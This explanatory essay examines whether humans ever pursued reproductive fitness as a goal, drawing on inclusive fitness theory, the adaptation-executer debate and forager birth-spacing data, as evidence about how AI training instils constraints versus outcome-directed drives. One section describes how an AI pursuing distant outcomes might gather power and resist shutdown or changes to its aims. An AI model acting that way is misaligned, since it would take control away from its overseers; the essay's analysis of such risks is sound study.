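# Whether Humans Ever Had Fitness as a Goal to Lose

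## The comparison between surviving rules and abandoned fitness

Human evolution is often cited in debates about how artificial intelligence (AI) systems acquire goals. Natural selection shaped the human mind by favouring the heritable traits that spread fastest, yet people in rich countries now have far fewer descendants than they could. They still avoid sex with close relatives and recoil from killing. Some take this as evidence that, in training processes generally, rules about acts last while drives toward outcomes do not. The objection is that humans never pursued reproductive success, so they had no such goal to lose. Deciding between these views requires some evolutionary biology, some demographic history, and care about what it means to have a goal.

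### Natural selection and inclusive fitness

Natural selection requires only that organisms reproduce, that offspring inherit their parents' design, that designs vary, and that some of the differences affect how fast organisms reproduce. The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, treat these conditions as the logical core of Darwinism. A design that reproduces faster than its rivals becomes more common with each generation, usually until the whole population has it.

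Fitness, in the simplest sense, is the number of offspring an individual leaves to the next generation. The writer Kaj Sotala, in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, gives an example with peppered moths. If 1% of a moth's offspring live to breed, and each survivor has 300 offspring, the average fitness is 0.01 × 300 = 3. Suppose a gene for dark wings, which hide a moth better in a sooty city, raises survival to 1.33% and so raises fitness to 4. If the two types start out equally common, this difference is enough for the fitter one to make up almost 90% of the population seven generations later.

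Counting an individual's own offspring leaves something out, because relatives carry copies of the same genes. A gene that makes its bearer help a relative can spread even if the bearer loses by it. The biologist William D. Hamilton worked out when this happens in the 1960s. As *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* states Hamilton's rule, selection favours a social behaviour if

*rb* − *c* > 0,

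where *c* is the fitness cost to the individual that performs the behaviour, *b* is the benefit to the recipient, and *r* is the genetic relatedness between them.

Suppose a bird gives up one chick of its own to help a full sibling raise three extra chicks. Full siblings have a relatedness of ½, so *rb* − *c* = ½ × 3 − 1 = ½, and a gene for this kind of help spreads. If the recipient is only a half-sibling, relatedness drops to ¼ and the result is ¼ × 3 − 1 = −¼, so the gene becomes rarer. The only difference between the two cases is the chance that the recipient carries the helper's gene.

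In *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014) drew on a long-term study of these birds, some of which help to care for young that are not their own. They found that helping lowers the helpers' own survival. They also note that field tests of Hamilton's rule are surprisingly rare, and that hardly any involve cooperatively breeding vertebrates.

This way of counting gives an organism's *inclusive fitness*, which is its effect on the spread of its genes through its own offspring and through relatives, weighted by relatedness. Hamilton's method, which the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2017) quotes in full in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, starts with the number of offspring an individual actually produces. It removes the effects of neighbours' help or harm, then adds the individual's own effects on those neighbours, each multiplied by relatedness.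 If the bird above would raise four chicks without help, its inclusive fitness is 4 when it helps no one and 4 − 1 + ½ × 3 = 4½ when it helps its full sibling. If a neighbour's help had brought it a fifth chick, that chick would count towards the neighbour's inclusive fitness instead.

This bookkeeping is exact only if the effects of different helpers simply add up and each effect depends on the helper's genes alone. Birch grants that real populations rarely meet those conditions, but argues that they hold approximately when the competing variants differ only slightly. New variants then spread if and only if they raise inclusive fitness, so it provides a stable standard of improvement. This makes it a *selection criterion*, meaning whatever determines which variants spread or stay, whether or not anything in the organism represents it. Birch distinguishes this from the much stronger idea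 that organisms end up behaving as if they were optimizing their inclusive fitness, which Birch considers a conjecture that may be true of some populations some of the time.

### Why a trait evolved and what moves the organism

Selection produces *adaptations*, features that exist because they solved a recurring problem in ancestral conditions. Tooby and Cosmides define an adaptation more fully as a set of characteristics that develops generation after generation from a genetic basis together with stable features of the environment. That genetic basis became established in the species because the characteristics dealt with some recurring feature of the world in a way that spread their own genes better than the alternatives at the time, through the reproduction of the individual or its relatives.

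Present conditions cannot explain an organism's design, because selection shaped it before they arose. The *ancestral environment* of an adaptation is the set of past conditions to which it is fitted. Tooby and Cosmides insist that this is a statistical composite rather than a place or period. It consists of the conditions that mattered to the adaptation, weighted by how often they occurred and how much they affected fitness. The eye and the capacity for language therefore have somewhat different ancestral environments.

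Adaptations also have to work with what an organism can perceive. No animal can perceive a coefficient of relatedness, so it has to rely on a *cue*, a perceivable sign of something it can't perceive directly. Growing up together is the usual example. According to Tooby and Cosmides, close contact in the first years of life reduces later sexual interest, which used to keep siblings from mating because children who grew up together were often kin.

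There are two good answers to why a parent gets up at three in the morning for a crying baby. One is that babies whose parents responded survived more often and passed on the genes behind the responsiveness, so the trait evolved. The other is that the parent hears the crying and loves the child. The evolutionary answer describes the history of a population, and nothing in that history has to be present in the parent's mind.

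Sotala illustrates the gap with a breeder who likes pale moths. In a population of 100, the breeder lets all the pale moths breed, along with three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. If each moth that breeds contributes a hundred egg or sperm cells, the gene for paleness leaves 45 copies for every copy it started with, and the gene for darkness leaves 32.5. Paleness therefore has the higher fitness, even though the breeder wanted pale moths rather than fitness and the moths wanted neither.

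Sotala concludes that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait but is not the target of selection. The target keeps changing, as when selection favoured dark wings in moths while the factories smoked and pale wings once the air cleared. Birch would disagree with part of this, because on Birch's account inclusive fitness is what stays constant while selection moves from one trait to another. They disagree about how best to describe selection, but neither description includes fitness among the things that a moth or a person wants.

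Tooby and Cosmides think the confusion comes from a habit of speech. Biologists talk of evolution's "goal" and of organisms "striving" for fitness, which makes it easy to believe that organisms share evolution's goal. They think an organism carries out the adaptations it has inherited, whether or not these now increase its fitness. They accept that organisms have goals, since some psychological mechanisms represent a state of the world and regulate behaviour until that state comes about.

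That last kind of mechanism resembles an *outcome-directed drive*, which is a motive to bring about a state of the world by whatever means work. An *action-level motive* is a motive to do or avoid a kind of act, regardless of the consequences, and a *constraint* is an action-level motive that forbids a kind of act. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates the difference with lying. Someone who accepts a prohibition on lying asks whether a statement would be a lie and, if so, doesn't make it. They may refuse to lie today even if refusing will predictably lead them to tell five lies later. Someone who aimed to minimize lies would tell the one lie today to avoid telling the five.

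### The comparison

With these terms the argument from human evolution runs as follows.

1. Selection for inclusive fitness gave humans rules about acts, such as the aversions to incest and to killing, and also a drive toward fitness.
2. In modern conditions people kept the rules and stopped pursuing fitness.
3. So an optimizing process instils constraints more durably than outcome-directed drives.
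4. So AI training, which is also an optimizing process, may do the same.

The argument works like a two-arm trial, comparing constraints with the drive toward fitness. Both arose in the same species through the same process of selection and went through the same upheaval in living conditions, so if one lasted and the other did not, the difference in the kind of motive is a natural candidate for the cause.

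The birth rate is the usual evidence that humans have abandoned fitness. In *What can fetish research tell us*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that couples averaged more than eight children in, for example, pioneer times and average about 1.5 in rich countries today, even though people in those countries have more resources for raising children. He attributes much of the decline to contraception.

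A better-known, pessimistic argument draws on the same facts. Sotala summarizes it before attacking it: evolution optimized humans for inclusive genetic fitness; humans did not end up explicitly optimizing for it, as their use of contraception shows; so people who optimize an AI for some goal should not expect the AI to pursue that goal. The comparison is more hopeful, because it adds that something survived intact. But it also requires that humans once had a drive for fitness and then lost it, whereas the pessimistic argument requires only that they do not pursue fitness now. Pessimists sometimes speak of such a loss too. In a passage that Sotala quotes, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes humans as staying aligned with reproductive fitness through the introduction of farming and breaking away much later, in a burst of new technology that included contraception.

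People care which motives last because they worry that AIs will seek power. An AI that wants some distant outcome has a reason to acquire money, computing capacity and influence, since these help with almost any outcome. It also has a reason to resist people who try to switch it off or change its aims, because then the outcome might never come about. In an earlier essay, Carlsmith says an AI will seek power for such reasons only if it makes plans and acts on them, cares at least a little about consequences, cares about them over a long enough period for power to be useful, and finds the venture worthwhile overall. An aversion to certain acts can keep the last condition from being met. Carlsmith imagines an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. Her reluctance to lie and steal counts against the plan however much she would like the money. An AI that refuses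 certain acts may likewise turn down useful power, and Carlsmith would rely on such motives for much of the safety of advanced AI. They don't guarantee safety, since an AI that also has far-reaching aims may look for a route to power that breaks none of its prohibitions. But if optimizing processes tend to leave constraints in place when circumstances change, designers have some reason to rely on them.

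### The objection

The objection goes after the fitness arm of the trial.

1. Humans never had a drive toward fitness.
2. What selection did install, the sex drive, is a proxy for fitness, and it operates at the level of acts.
3. The sex drive survived modern conditions.
4. So the comparison has no second arm. Modern people did not lose an outcome-directed drive that selection had given them.

A *proxy* is something that motivates an organism and used to go along with fitness, but is not fitness itself. Alexander describes sexual desire in these terms: evolution left people interested in sex, which reliably led to children in the ancestral environment, and contraception later let people have sex without having children. On this account, the desire persisted but no longer reliably led to children.

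The most quoted source for the claim that humans never had a drive toward fitness is Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter*. Yudkowsky points out that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the 20th century. People feel no instinctive revulsion at condoms, and the brain does not check whether sex could produce a child before allowing pleasure. Carlsmith likewise argues that selection could not have aimed human motives directly at inclusive fitness, because humans lacked the concept. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's coauthor on a book about AI risk, hopes it is uncontroversial that humans do not literally optimize for fitness and regularly trade it off against other things they value. This claim is too weak to support the objection, because a person can trade something off and still want it a little.

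Whether humans ever had a drive toward fitness is partly a question about concepts. If having the drive requires an idea of inclusive fitness, the answer depends on when that idea appeared. If it only requires acting, across a wide range of circumstances, as someone who wanted to spread their genes would act, the answer depends on evidence about how people reproduced. How to classify the sex drive is also mostly a conceptual question, because a person who wants sex wants to do something but may also plan for weeks to bring about the circumstances for it.

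Other premises are empirical: that the aversions to incest and killing lasted, that the sex drive lasted, and that people once pursued fitness, however it is defined, and then stopped. Even the idea that humans fail by evolution's standard is open to dispute. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* treats the same history as a triumph, because human intelligence has enormously increased what evolution is supposed to be optimizing. The step from humans to optimizing processes in general is an induction from a single species, and the further step to AI training is an analogy. How well either step supports its conclusion depends on facts about selection and training.

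The objection's conclusion follows only if we also assume that nothing besides the sex drive could fill the empty side of the comparison. Sotala names two other desires that selection gave people, one to have children for its own sake and another to care for and protect children, including other people's. Both sound like wishes about how the world should turn out.

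## What it would mean to have fitness as a goal

Nobody can lose a goal they never had, so the objection depends on what counts as having one. "Humans had fitness as a goal" could mean any of four things:

1. People consciously aimed at it. They had the idea of leaving many descendants, or of spreading their genes, and they planned accordingly.
2. Something in their brains represented fitness and steered their behaviour towards it, although they were unaware of this.
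3. In some range of environments they behaved as a fitness maximizer would, with no such goal inside them. This is *as-if maximizing*.
4. They were the product of selection for fitness. Their traits had spread because those traits raised the fitness of earlier bearers.

A thermostat has an internal target without any awareness. It compares a temperature sensor's reading with a setting and switches the boiler on when the reading is too low. An engineer can point to the part that holds the setting, and anyone can turn the dial to get a warmer room. The thermostat's target is the sensor reading, although to an observer it behaves as if the target were the temperature of the room. If someone puts a candle under the sensor, the boiler stays off even when the room is cold. The manufacturer made the thermostat to earn money, but no part of it represents money.

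The anthropologist Donald Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, counts the human taste for sugar as an adaptation whether or not it is still beneficial. People who liked sweet things ate roughly what a fitness maximizer would have eaten when calories were scarce, but they don't in a supermarket. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* says that if taste buds were trying to maximize fitness, people whose diet had too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. Tooby and Cosmides mention saccharin, which people like even though it has the sweetness that used to signal nourishment without the nourishment. The taste is therefore for sweetness, and it stayed the same when its effect on fitness changed.

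Suppose a man reads about Hamilton's rule at thirty and resolves to have as many descendants as he can. He has a conscious aim, but he may turn out to be infertile, or pursue it so foolishly that he has fewer children than his brother, and then he never behaves as a competent fitness maximizer would. His resolution is also not a product of selection by Tooby and Cosmides's criterion, which counts only features that recur across generations as adaptations. Selection did produce his brain, but it also produced the brain of a monk who vows to have no children, so their shared origin doesn't tell us which of them wants descendants.

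Of the four, only a conscious aim and an internal target are goals that an organism could lose. The man can change his mind, and an injury could destroy a setting in the brain. An organism cannot lose its ancestry. As-if maximizing can end without any change in the organism, as it did when people with a taste for sugar gained access to supermarkets. So people could have stopped behaving as though they were pursuing fitness without losing any motive, and the comparison with the surviving rules requires that they lost one.

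As long as a cue and fitness go together, an organism that follows the cue behaves the same way as one that pursues fitness. Their behaviour differs only when the environment separates the two, so mistakes are the best evidence of the mechanism behind the behaviour. Tooby and Cosmides, in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Generation of Culture, Part I*, compare this with research on how people acquire grammar, where errors can be as informative as correct sentences. A child who says "goed" has picked up a rule for the past tense. Similarly, someone who feels no desire for a suitable, unrelated partner because the two grew up together has a mechanism that responds to childhood company, not to kinship itself.

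### The dispute of 1987 to 1990

In the late 1980s, researchers on human evolution disagreed about which of these senses fits people. Some tried to show that present-day customs raise fitness, for instance by comparing the number of children born to Tibetans who did and did not live in marriages with several husbands. In 1988 the primatologist Robin Dunbar supplied a general theory for this work. In a passage that Symons quotes, Dunbar attributed the variety of social systems within a species to a single "deep structure rule", such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". Following the same rule takes different behaviour in different places. The biologist Austin Hughes had written in 1987 that humans can read their social environment, work out with reasonable certainty which behaviour would maximize their inclusive fitness, and adopt it.

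It is unclear whether a "deep structure rule" is an internal target or just a compact description of as-if maximizing. Varied behaviour does not show that organisms have a rule about offspring in either sense. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a cleaner fish, *Labroides dimidiata*, which typically starts life as a female and turns into a male when it becomes the largest fish in its group. Two fish with the same genes can therefore differ in sex and behaviour, each in a way that suits its position. The adaptation is the conditional rule "change to male if you are the largest", which refers to size, not offspring. Many such narrow rules could together produce a lot of flexible, well-suited behaviour.

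The zoologist Richard Alexander (1990) and the anthropologist Paul Turke more carefully proposed that people have a conscious planning faculty, which lets them imagine how social situations might go before they act. Turke thought it had evolved to deal with the new social conditions that people with culture keep creating. According to Tooby and Cosmides, he considered it not perfectly general, but general enough to make modern human behaviour maximize inclusive fitness.

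Richard Alexander held that the goals people seek may be distant correlates of reproductive success. He did not say that people want offspring above everything else. A man may seek a reputation, for example. Reputation tends to go with power, power with wealth, and wealth with the means to raise a family. The man may have no conscious desire for reproductive success, and may vehemently deny that it is his goal. Alexander thus gives up the idea that fitness is a conscious aim. He still claims that people act as if they were maximizing it, and he makes a suggestion about the faculty that produces this behavior.

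Tooby and Cosmides accepted that humans evolved to plan, and that planning let them live in far more places than they otherwise could. But a plan needs a goal, and they argued that the goals come from cues that went along with fitness in the past, such as a good diet or sexual satisfaction. Modern technology is very good at producing these cues without the fitness benefits that used to accompany them. Narcotics give highs that people once got only from doing something useful, and films and novels provide gossip about fictional people. A planner with these cues as goals will plan to get the drug or the film, however intelligent it is.

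Symons found it odd that some researchers credited consciousness with maximizing fitness. Consciousness ordinarily means awareness, yet the same researchers insisted that people are unaware of striving for fitness, and even that they strive better because they are unaware. Symons also observed that when people in industrial societies think about family size, most consciously choose to have far fewer children than they know they could have. They know this because some couples much like them have very large families, but few people follow those couples' example.

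Symons also objected to Turke's description of maladaptive behaviour in new environments as potentially "off track". A hand with six fingers is off track, he argued, because the human design specifies five. Behaviour that fails to maximize fitness is not off track in this sense, because maximizing fitness is "instantiated nowhere, neither in the design nor in the designer". It would be off track if some being had made humans because it wanted them to multiply. Symons borrowed a comparison from Turke to criticize Dunbar's rule, saying it would be like a chess program consisting only of the rule "win", which sets a standard of success but gives the program no way to choose a move.

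Tooby and Cosmides thought competent biologists had come to believe otherwise because of loose talk about evolution's "goal" and a real resemblance between selection and mechanisms that home in on a target. Both work by feedback, so it is easy to confuse the evolutionary process with the psychological mechanisms it produces. They suspect that people make this mistake because they are conscious of their own planning and their guesses about other people's motives, but not of most of what they innately understand about physical causes. Even physicists say informally that a muon "wants to decay".

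The philosopher David Buller traced part of the confusion between motives and evolved functions to the phrase "in order to", in an essay that Ed Hagen reproduces with replies in *Response to Buller*. The phrase can give a motive, as when I go to the freezer in order to get ice cream, or only an evolved function, as when a male lion kills cubs in order to bring their mother into oestrus. It is therefore easy to confuse the two and say that people seek status in order to attract partners in order to reproduce, as though reproduction were also a motive.

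In 1988 the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson denied that fitness is "a superordinate 'goal' in any direct sense", meaning a goal that a person's other goals serve. Buller thought that they forgot this when they discussed infanticide. Among the Yanomamö of Amazonia, a taboo forbids a woman to have sex from when she discovers she is pregnant until she has weaned the child, and some young couples killed an infant to resume their sex life sooner. Daly and Wilson considered this inconsistent with evolutionary predictions. Buller replied that it is a paradox only if the desire for sex is subordinate to a desire to reproduce. Hagen defended them, arguing that it is still puzzling that a sexual motive outweighed a parental one, when selection should have favoured the reverse. On either account, a sexual desire competed with a parental one, and no third desire, for more descendants, decided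 between them.

The goal could still be unconscious. The biologists Robin Baker and Mark Bellis suggested that a man who "accidentally" slips out of a condom may be following unconscious programming for reproduction. Buller asked why such accidents aren't much more common, then, and why women don't forget their pills more often. The psychologist David Buss had similarly asked why men aren't all queuing to donate to sperm banks. Hagen agrees with Buller and gives an example of what unconscious processes do instead. If people prefer symmetrical bodies because symmetry used to indicate good genes, then the brain computes symmetry and the person feels attraction. "Good genes" appears only in the explanation of why the preference evolved. The evidence from condoms and sperm banks counts heavily against a strong unconscious drive to reproduce, but much less against a weak one.

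Tooby and Cosmides argued, in a now widely used phrase, that organisms are "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". They explained that selection cannot "see" an individual in a particular situation and tailor its behaviour to what that situation requires. Selection changes populations over generations and does not act at the moment of choice. Yudkowsky restated the idea in 2007 with the example of a Phillips screwdriver, which does not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw, whatever its designer intended.

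Executing instructions can be a way of pursuing a goal. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, did nothing except execute instructions, but these included a score for how good a position was, which it used to compare moves. That score gave it a target that its engineers could find in the code. Organisms might likewise pursue fitness by executing adaptations, but a taste for sugar contains no score for fitness. Whether anything else in the human brain contains one is an empirical question, and calling humans "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-seekers assumes that nothing does.

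### Why a general fitness maximizer cannot exist

Symons had a stronger reason for rejecting Dunbar's rule. He argued that it was impossible to follow. A *general fitness maximizer* would be a mechanism that works out, in any environment, what would most increase fitness, and does it. Tooby and Cosmides point out that such a mechanism would displace every other design in its population, and eventually all other life, since every rival would do worse on some occasion. But they think such a mechanism is impossible even in principle.

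1. An organism acts on decisions, and it makes decisions by rules.
2. Fitness is a long-term consequence of an act, so the organism cannot observe it when it acts.
3. A decision rule must therefore rely on a cue that goes with a good outcome.
4. Whether a cue goes with a good outcome depends on the environment.
5. Across all possible environments, any cue goes with any outcome equally often, so no cue carries information.
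6. A rule without information can only decide at random, and random decisions don't maximize fitness anywhere.

Their example is the Israeli kibbutz, a communal settlement where unrelated children grew up together in small groups. They set out what happens to the same two cues before and after such a change in the environment:

| Cue | When children grow up with their siblings | When children grow up with non-relatives |
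|---|---|---|
| Raised together | No sex with a sibling | No sex with a non-sibling |
| Not raised together | Sex with a non-sibling | Sex with a sibling |

Some invented numbers illustrate the reversal. Suppose the rule is "avoid those you grew up with", and 95% of the people it excludes are siblings. Suppose also that excluding a sibling gains one unit of fitness, in the form of healthier children, and that excluding a suitable partner loses a tenth of a unit, because other partners are usually available. For every 100 people excluded, the rule yields 95 × 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 94.5 units. In a settlement where only 2% of childhood companions are siblings, the same rule yields 2 × 1 − 98 × 0.1 = −7.8 units, so someone without the aversion would do better. The person with the aversion has the same feelings and acts on them the same way in both places.

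A more complex rule that adjusted for the change would still rely on cues. For example, "avoid those you grew up with unless adults tell you that they aren't your relatives" relies on what adults say, which fails as a cue when they lie or don't know who the father is. Learning from experience also requires a cue to tell success from failure, so the organism has to start with a cue it did not learn.

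Cosmides and Tooby had already looked for a cue that could serve this purpose in every part of life. In *From Evolution to Behavior* (1987), they treated a person's number of grandchildren by the end of life as a fair measure of inclusive fitness, and asked whether anyone could live by the rule "choose whatever will produce more grandchildren".

They start with the choice between eating fruit and eating faeces. Someone who eats fruit and has five grandchildren can't know whether eating faeces would have led to eight, because nobody can live two lives that differ only in this choice and compare the results. Copying other people helps only if they have already solved the problem. Treating their lives as natural experiments is a little better, but those lives differ in countless other ways, and the observer needs to eat today and can't wait two generations for the result. Choosing by smell would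 work, but only because humans inherit a disgust for faeces. The smell isn't bad in itself, since it attracts dung flies. A person who relies on disgust is therefore using specific inherited knowledge about food, not working out which food will lead to more grandchildren.

A person with fitness as a goal would also have too many options to consider. When a tiger charges, they could run, sing or do any number of other things, and a rule about grandchildren gives no order in which to consider them. An animal that inherits a short list (flee, fight or hide) reacts faster and lives longer. There is also no general sign that something has gone wrong, and what counts as an error differs between sex, helping and disease. A woman who has sex with her brother and with other men around the same time, and then miscarries, cannot tell which event was responsible. If she somehow learned that sex with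 kin is a mistake, she might generalize and avoid kin altogether. That would also be a mistake, because she should help them and ask them for help, though she should keep her distance when she is contagious.

Cosmides and Tooby compare a rule such as "maximize your inclusive fitness" with the commandment to "love your neighbour as yourself". The commandment does not settle who pays when one person's ox falls into another's pit. They say this is why people wrote the Talmud, which interprets the law for concrete situations.

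The argument is a good one, but it excludes less than it seems to. Hagen states the step about the future most bluntly, saying that without time travel nobody can compute their current fitness, so nobody can maximize it. By that standard nobody could save for a pension, since they can't observe its eventual value either. People aim at future outcomes by predicting them. Feedback on fitness does come unusually late, since a saver sees a balance every year, whereas grandchildren take decades to arrive. Even this is a matter of degree, because parents can see within weeks whether a baby is thriving.

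The step about cues depends on giving equal weight to all possible environments. No organism lives in all of them, and the environments people have lived in share a great deal. Rotten food makes people ill almost everywhere, and babies always need feeding. With the invented numbers above, avoiding childhood companions as mates increases fitness whenever more than one in eleven of them is a sibling, so the rule would keep working through a good deal of social change, even though it fails in a kibbutz.

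So the argument rules out a perfect maximizer in every environment, but not a good approximation in the environments where people have mostly lived. Tooby and Cosmides sometimes write as if it ruled out both, as in 1989, when they described even a mind that works "as if" it were an inclusive fitness maximizer as impossible in principle. Yet in the same paper they in effect accept a limited kind of as-if maximizing, because they hold that the mechanisms behind human culture could not have evolved unless they kept behaviour adaptive in the Pleistocene, the long period before farming.

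The test of the grandchildren rule has a similar limit. It shows that a person could not live by that rule alone, without other inherited preferences or knowledge. Many chess programs have winning as their target, even though they also need a great deal of machinery for choosing moves. An ancestor who already found faeces disgusting and tigers frightening could also have wanted grandchildren, and let that wish guide large decisions, such as whom a daughter should marry or which child to feed in a famine. This is compatible with Cosmides and Tooby's conclusion that *some* innate mechanisms must be specialized, and that people pursue goals which are, or once were, correlated with fitness. Having surviving grandchildren is such a goal, and it is much closer to fitness than eating sugar is.

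### Why people don't live for grandchildren

People had the concept of a grandchild, and could count their own, long before Hamilton developed the concept of inclusive fitness. This weakens the explanation that selection could not make fitness a human goal because humans lacked the concept, since selection could have made them want as many grandchildren as possible. The number of grandchildren would still be a proxy for fitness, because it leaves out nephews and nieces and would include a baby swapped at birth. But someone who cared about little else would use the wealth and good hospitals of a rich country to have a very large family.

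Hardly anyone is like this. Many people would be pleased to have a few grandchildren and alarmed to have a hundred. Most days they think far more about comfort, company, status and whatever they are curious about. People do seem to want descendants, but only moderately, and a small number is enough to satisfy them. So the objection is right that people had no general fitness maximizer, and probably right that they had no dominant wish for descendants. But it goes too far if it means that selection gave people no preference about how many descendants they leave.

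Perhaps selection didn't make the wish for grandchildren dominant because the wish had little to add. Before reliable contraception, people who wanted sex, food and standing in the group, and who loved the children that resulted, usually got grandchildren without aiming at them. An extra desire for grandchildren would have changed what people did only when their other desires made grandchildren less likely. Selection also has no foresight, so it could not strengthen the wish in preparation for contraception. This explains a good deal, but those other desires surely did make grandchildren less likely sometimes, as with the Yanomamö couples.

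Another possibility is that planning for grandchildren worked badly. Someone who decides whether to forgive a friend by estimating the effect on their descendants forty years later will take a long time and probably get the wrong answer. Affection and anger are quicker, and selection has adjusted them over many generations according to their usual results. This explanation is convincing for ordinary decisions but less so for marriage or migration, which people may think about for months anyway.

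The order of evolution may also matter, because hunger, lust and attachment to the young are far older than the ability to imagine a grandchild. Selection modifies existing traits, and each change has to be an advantage when it appears. A new goal could control behaviour only if the old motives weakened, and an animal with weaker hunger and a still unreliable ability to plan would do worse than its neighbours.

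Or the difficulty may lie in how genes build brains. A mutation can make sugar taste sweeter by altering a taste receptor, but a child has to learn what a grandchild is, and there may be no small genetic change that attaches a strong desire to something learned. This can't be the full explanation, because selection has produced mechanisms that identify things with no fixed appearance. Tooby and Cosmides explain that no one could inherit knowledge of their own mother's face, but a mechanism can identify her as the woman who nursed and looked after them in infancy. Newly hatched geese similarly learn to recognize the first large moving thing that stays near them. A mechanism of this kind might identify a grandchild as the baby of someone the grandparent brought up. The affection many grandparents feel suggests that something like this exists, though loving the grandchildren they have is not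 the same as wanting as many as possible.

Buller also argues that selection would have favoured a mind that turned to general reasoning whenever a specialized mechanism persistently failed at what it evolved to do. Buller uses this against the idea of hidden reproductive goals, since if people had them, reasoning would have taken over and people would be much better at reproducing than they are. Hagen answers that no adaptation can be general, although some may specialize in executive tasks, such as making sure that a person runs from the tiger before eating the fruit. That doesn't quite answer Buller, whose argument needs only a specialized executive that detects failure. Cosmides and Tooby have a better reply. They argue that the executive would need a sign of failure that works for sex, food, friendship and disease alike, and the only candidate they consider, the number of grandchildren,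 is known too late to act on.

These explanations are compatible, and all of them predict the moderate wish for children that people seem to have, so that wish is poor evidence for choosing between them. Their predictions about what should happen next differ. If the wish stayed moderate because a stronger one would have added few descendants, contraception has changed that, and selection should now favour people who want large families for their own sake. If genetic changes can't easily strengthen the wish, it may stay moderate even if a stronger one would lead to many more descendants. Tooby and Cosmides would expect no quick answer, because culture changes much faster than selection can adapt people to it.

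## Whether people ever behaved as if they pursued fitness

Someone who defends the comparison can concede that humans never had fitness as a goal and still make a weaker claim. Perhaps people once behaved as if they were maximizing fitness, and stopped doing so in modern conditions even though they kept the same rules. For that to be true, their behaviour must have come fairly close to maximizing fitness in the past and must fall well short of it now.

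A high birth rate alone would not show that people behaved as if they pursued fitness. Mace points out in *When not to have another baby* that an organism that reproduced at the maximum rate would not succeed in the real world, because children compete for what their parents can give. As an invented example, suppose a woman can bear children for twenty years. If she gives birth every two years, she has ten children, and if 35% survive, she raises 3.5 on average. If she gives birth every four years, she has five, and if 80% survive, she raises four. If she gives birth every five years, she has four, and if 90% survive, she raises 3.6. A fitness maximizer would choose the four-year gap and have half as many births as she could.

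### Birth spacing among foragers

In 1986 the anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones looked for this pattern among the !Kung, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa. !Kung women have about five children each, which is few for foragers, and Blurton Jones asked whether this left them with fewer descendants. He found that children born close together died much more often. According to *A Novel Quantitative Approach to Women's Reproductive Strategies*, the survival of !Kung children improved as the gap between births lengthened, up to about 72 months. In Blurton Jones's analysis, the effect was strong enough that the long gaps !Kung women actually had were close to the best possible for leaving descendants.

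If that is right, !Kung women did what a fitness maximizer would have done, but they didn't need to work it out. In *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016) explain that undernutrition, heavy work and prolonged breastfeeding all make conception less likely. They think female physiology makes most of this adjustment by responding to the mother's condition, without her consciously monitoring what another birth would lead to.

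The result has not held up well elsewhere. Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado repeated the analysis with the Ache, foragers in Paraguay who average about eight births per woman. *Some current ideas about the evolution of the human life history*, by Blurton Jones, Hawkes and O'Connell, reports that short gaps between births went with more deaths among Ache children, even after Hill and Hurtado allowed for the mother's age and weight and for the early death of the previous baby. But the effect was far too weak to justify the gaps that Ache women left, and the optimal gaps in the model were much shorter.

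Henry Harpending argued that sexually transmitted diseases had lowered the !Kung's fertility after larger numbers of herders arrived in the 1950s. If so, infection partly caused the low birth rate that had looked like a fine adjustment to !Kung conditions.

Later researchers compared women's total number of births with the survival of their children. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder report that no such study of hunter-gatherers, including one of the !Kung, has found the expected trade-off between births and child survival. Among farmers, high fertility does go with more child deaths, but only one study found that the women with the most births had fewer surviving children than women with somewhat fewer births. In the other studies, an extra birth still meant more surviving children on average. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* found a trade-off among pre-industrial Finns between the number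 of children and how well those children did, but a trade-off can exist without being steep enough for having fewer children to increase a woman's fitness.

These comparisons are hard to interpret because families differ. A rich family can afford many children and also feed them well, which hides the harm that having many children can do to each child. But parents who lose a baby often have another, which makes large families look more dangerous to children than they are. Relatives can hide this harm too. Blurton Jones and colleagues describe a grandmother who goes to help the daughter with too many small children, which hides the effects of the daughter's mistake.

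The age at which women have their first child fits the idea of maximizing fitness better. Hill and Hurtado found that heavier Ache women had their next baby sooner, so a girl who delays motherhood to grow bigger gains fertility later. But she also loses reproductive years and may die before she starts. The best compromise they calculated was close to 17.5, the age at which Ache women actually have their first child. With !Kung data the model gave an age of about 19, which also fitted. However, it predicted heavier mothers than the Ache have. Fast-growing Ache girls also have their first baby earlier than slow-growing ones, as the model implies. This is probably the best evidence that humans have behaved as if they were maximizing fitness, and hormones that control growth and puberty could produce this behavior in a person who had never thought about descendants.

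### What counting children can reveal

Other researchers looked for a match in things that people do choose. In 1988 Napoleon Chagnon found that Yanomamö men who had killed someone had more children on average than men of about the same age who had not. Turke took this as evidence that Yanomamö men have an adaptation for seeking a reputation for fierceness.

Symons answered that Chagnon had counted killings, not reputations, and had not proposed any hypothesis about an adaptation. Chagnon assumed only that people copy successful behaviour and strive for whatever their culture esteems. He would hardly have given up these assumptions if the killers had turned out to have fewer children, so the result could not test them. Symons remarked that people who step out of the way of oncoming trucks probably also have more children than people who don't, but that we learn almost nothing from this about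 how they see the truck or decide to move.

Symons also listed general reasons why such correlations mislead. One that matters a great deal for killers is that a count of living men leaves out the dead. Suppose 100 men take up raiding, 40 of them die childless, and the 60 survivors have five children each, for a total of 300. If 100 men who stay at home have 3.5 children each, their total is 350. A visitor who interviewed the living would find that raiders had more children on average, even though the 100 men who took up raiding had fewer in total.

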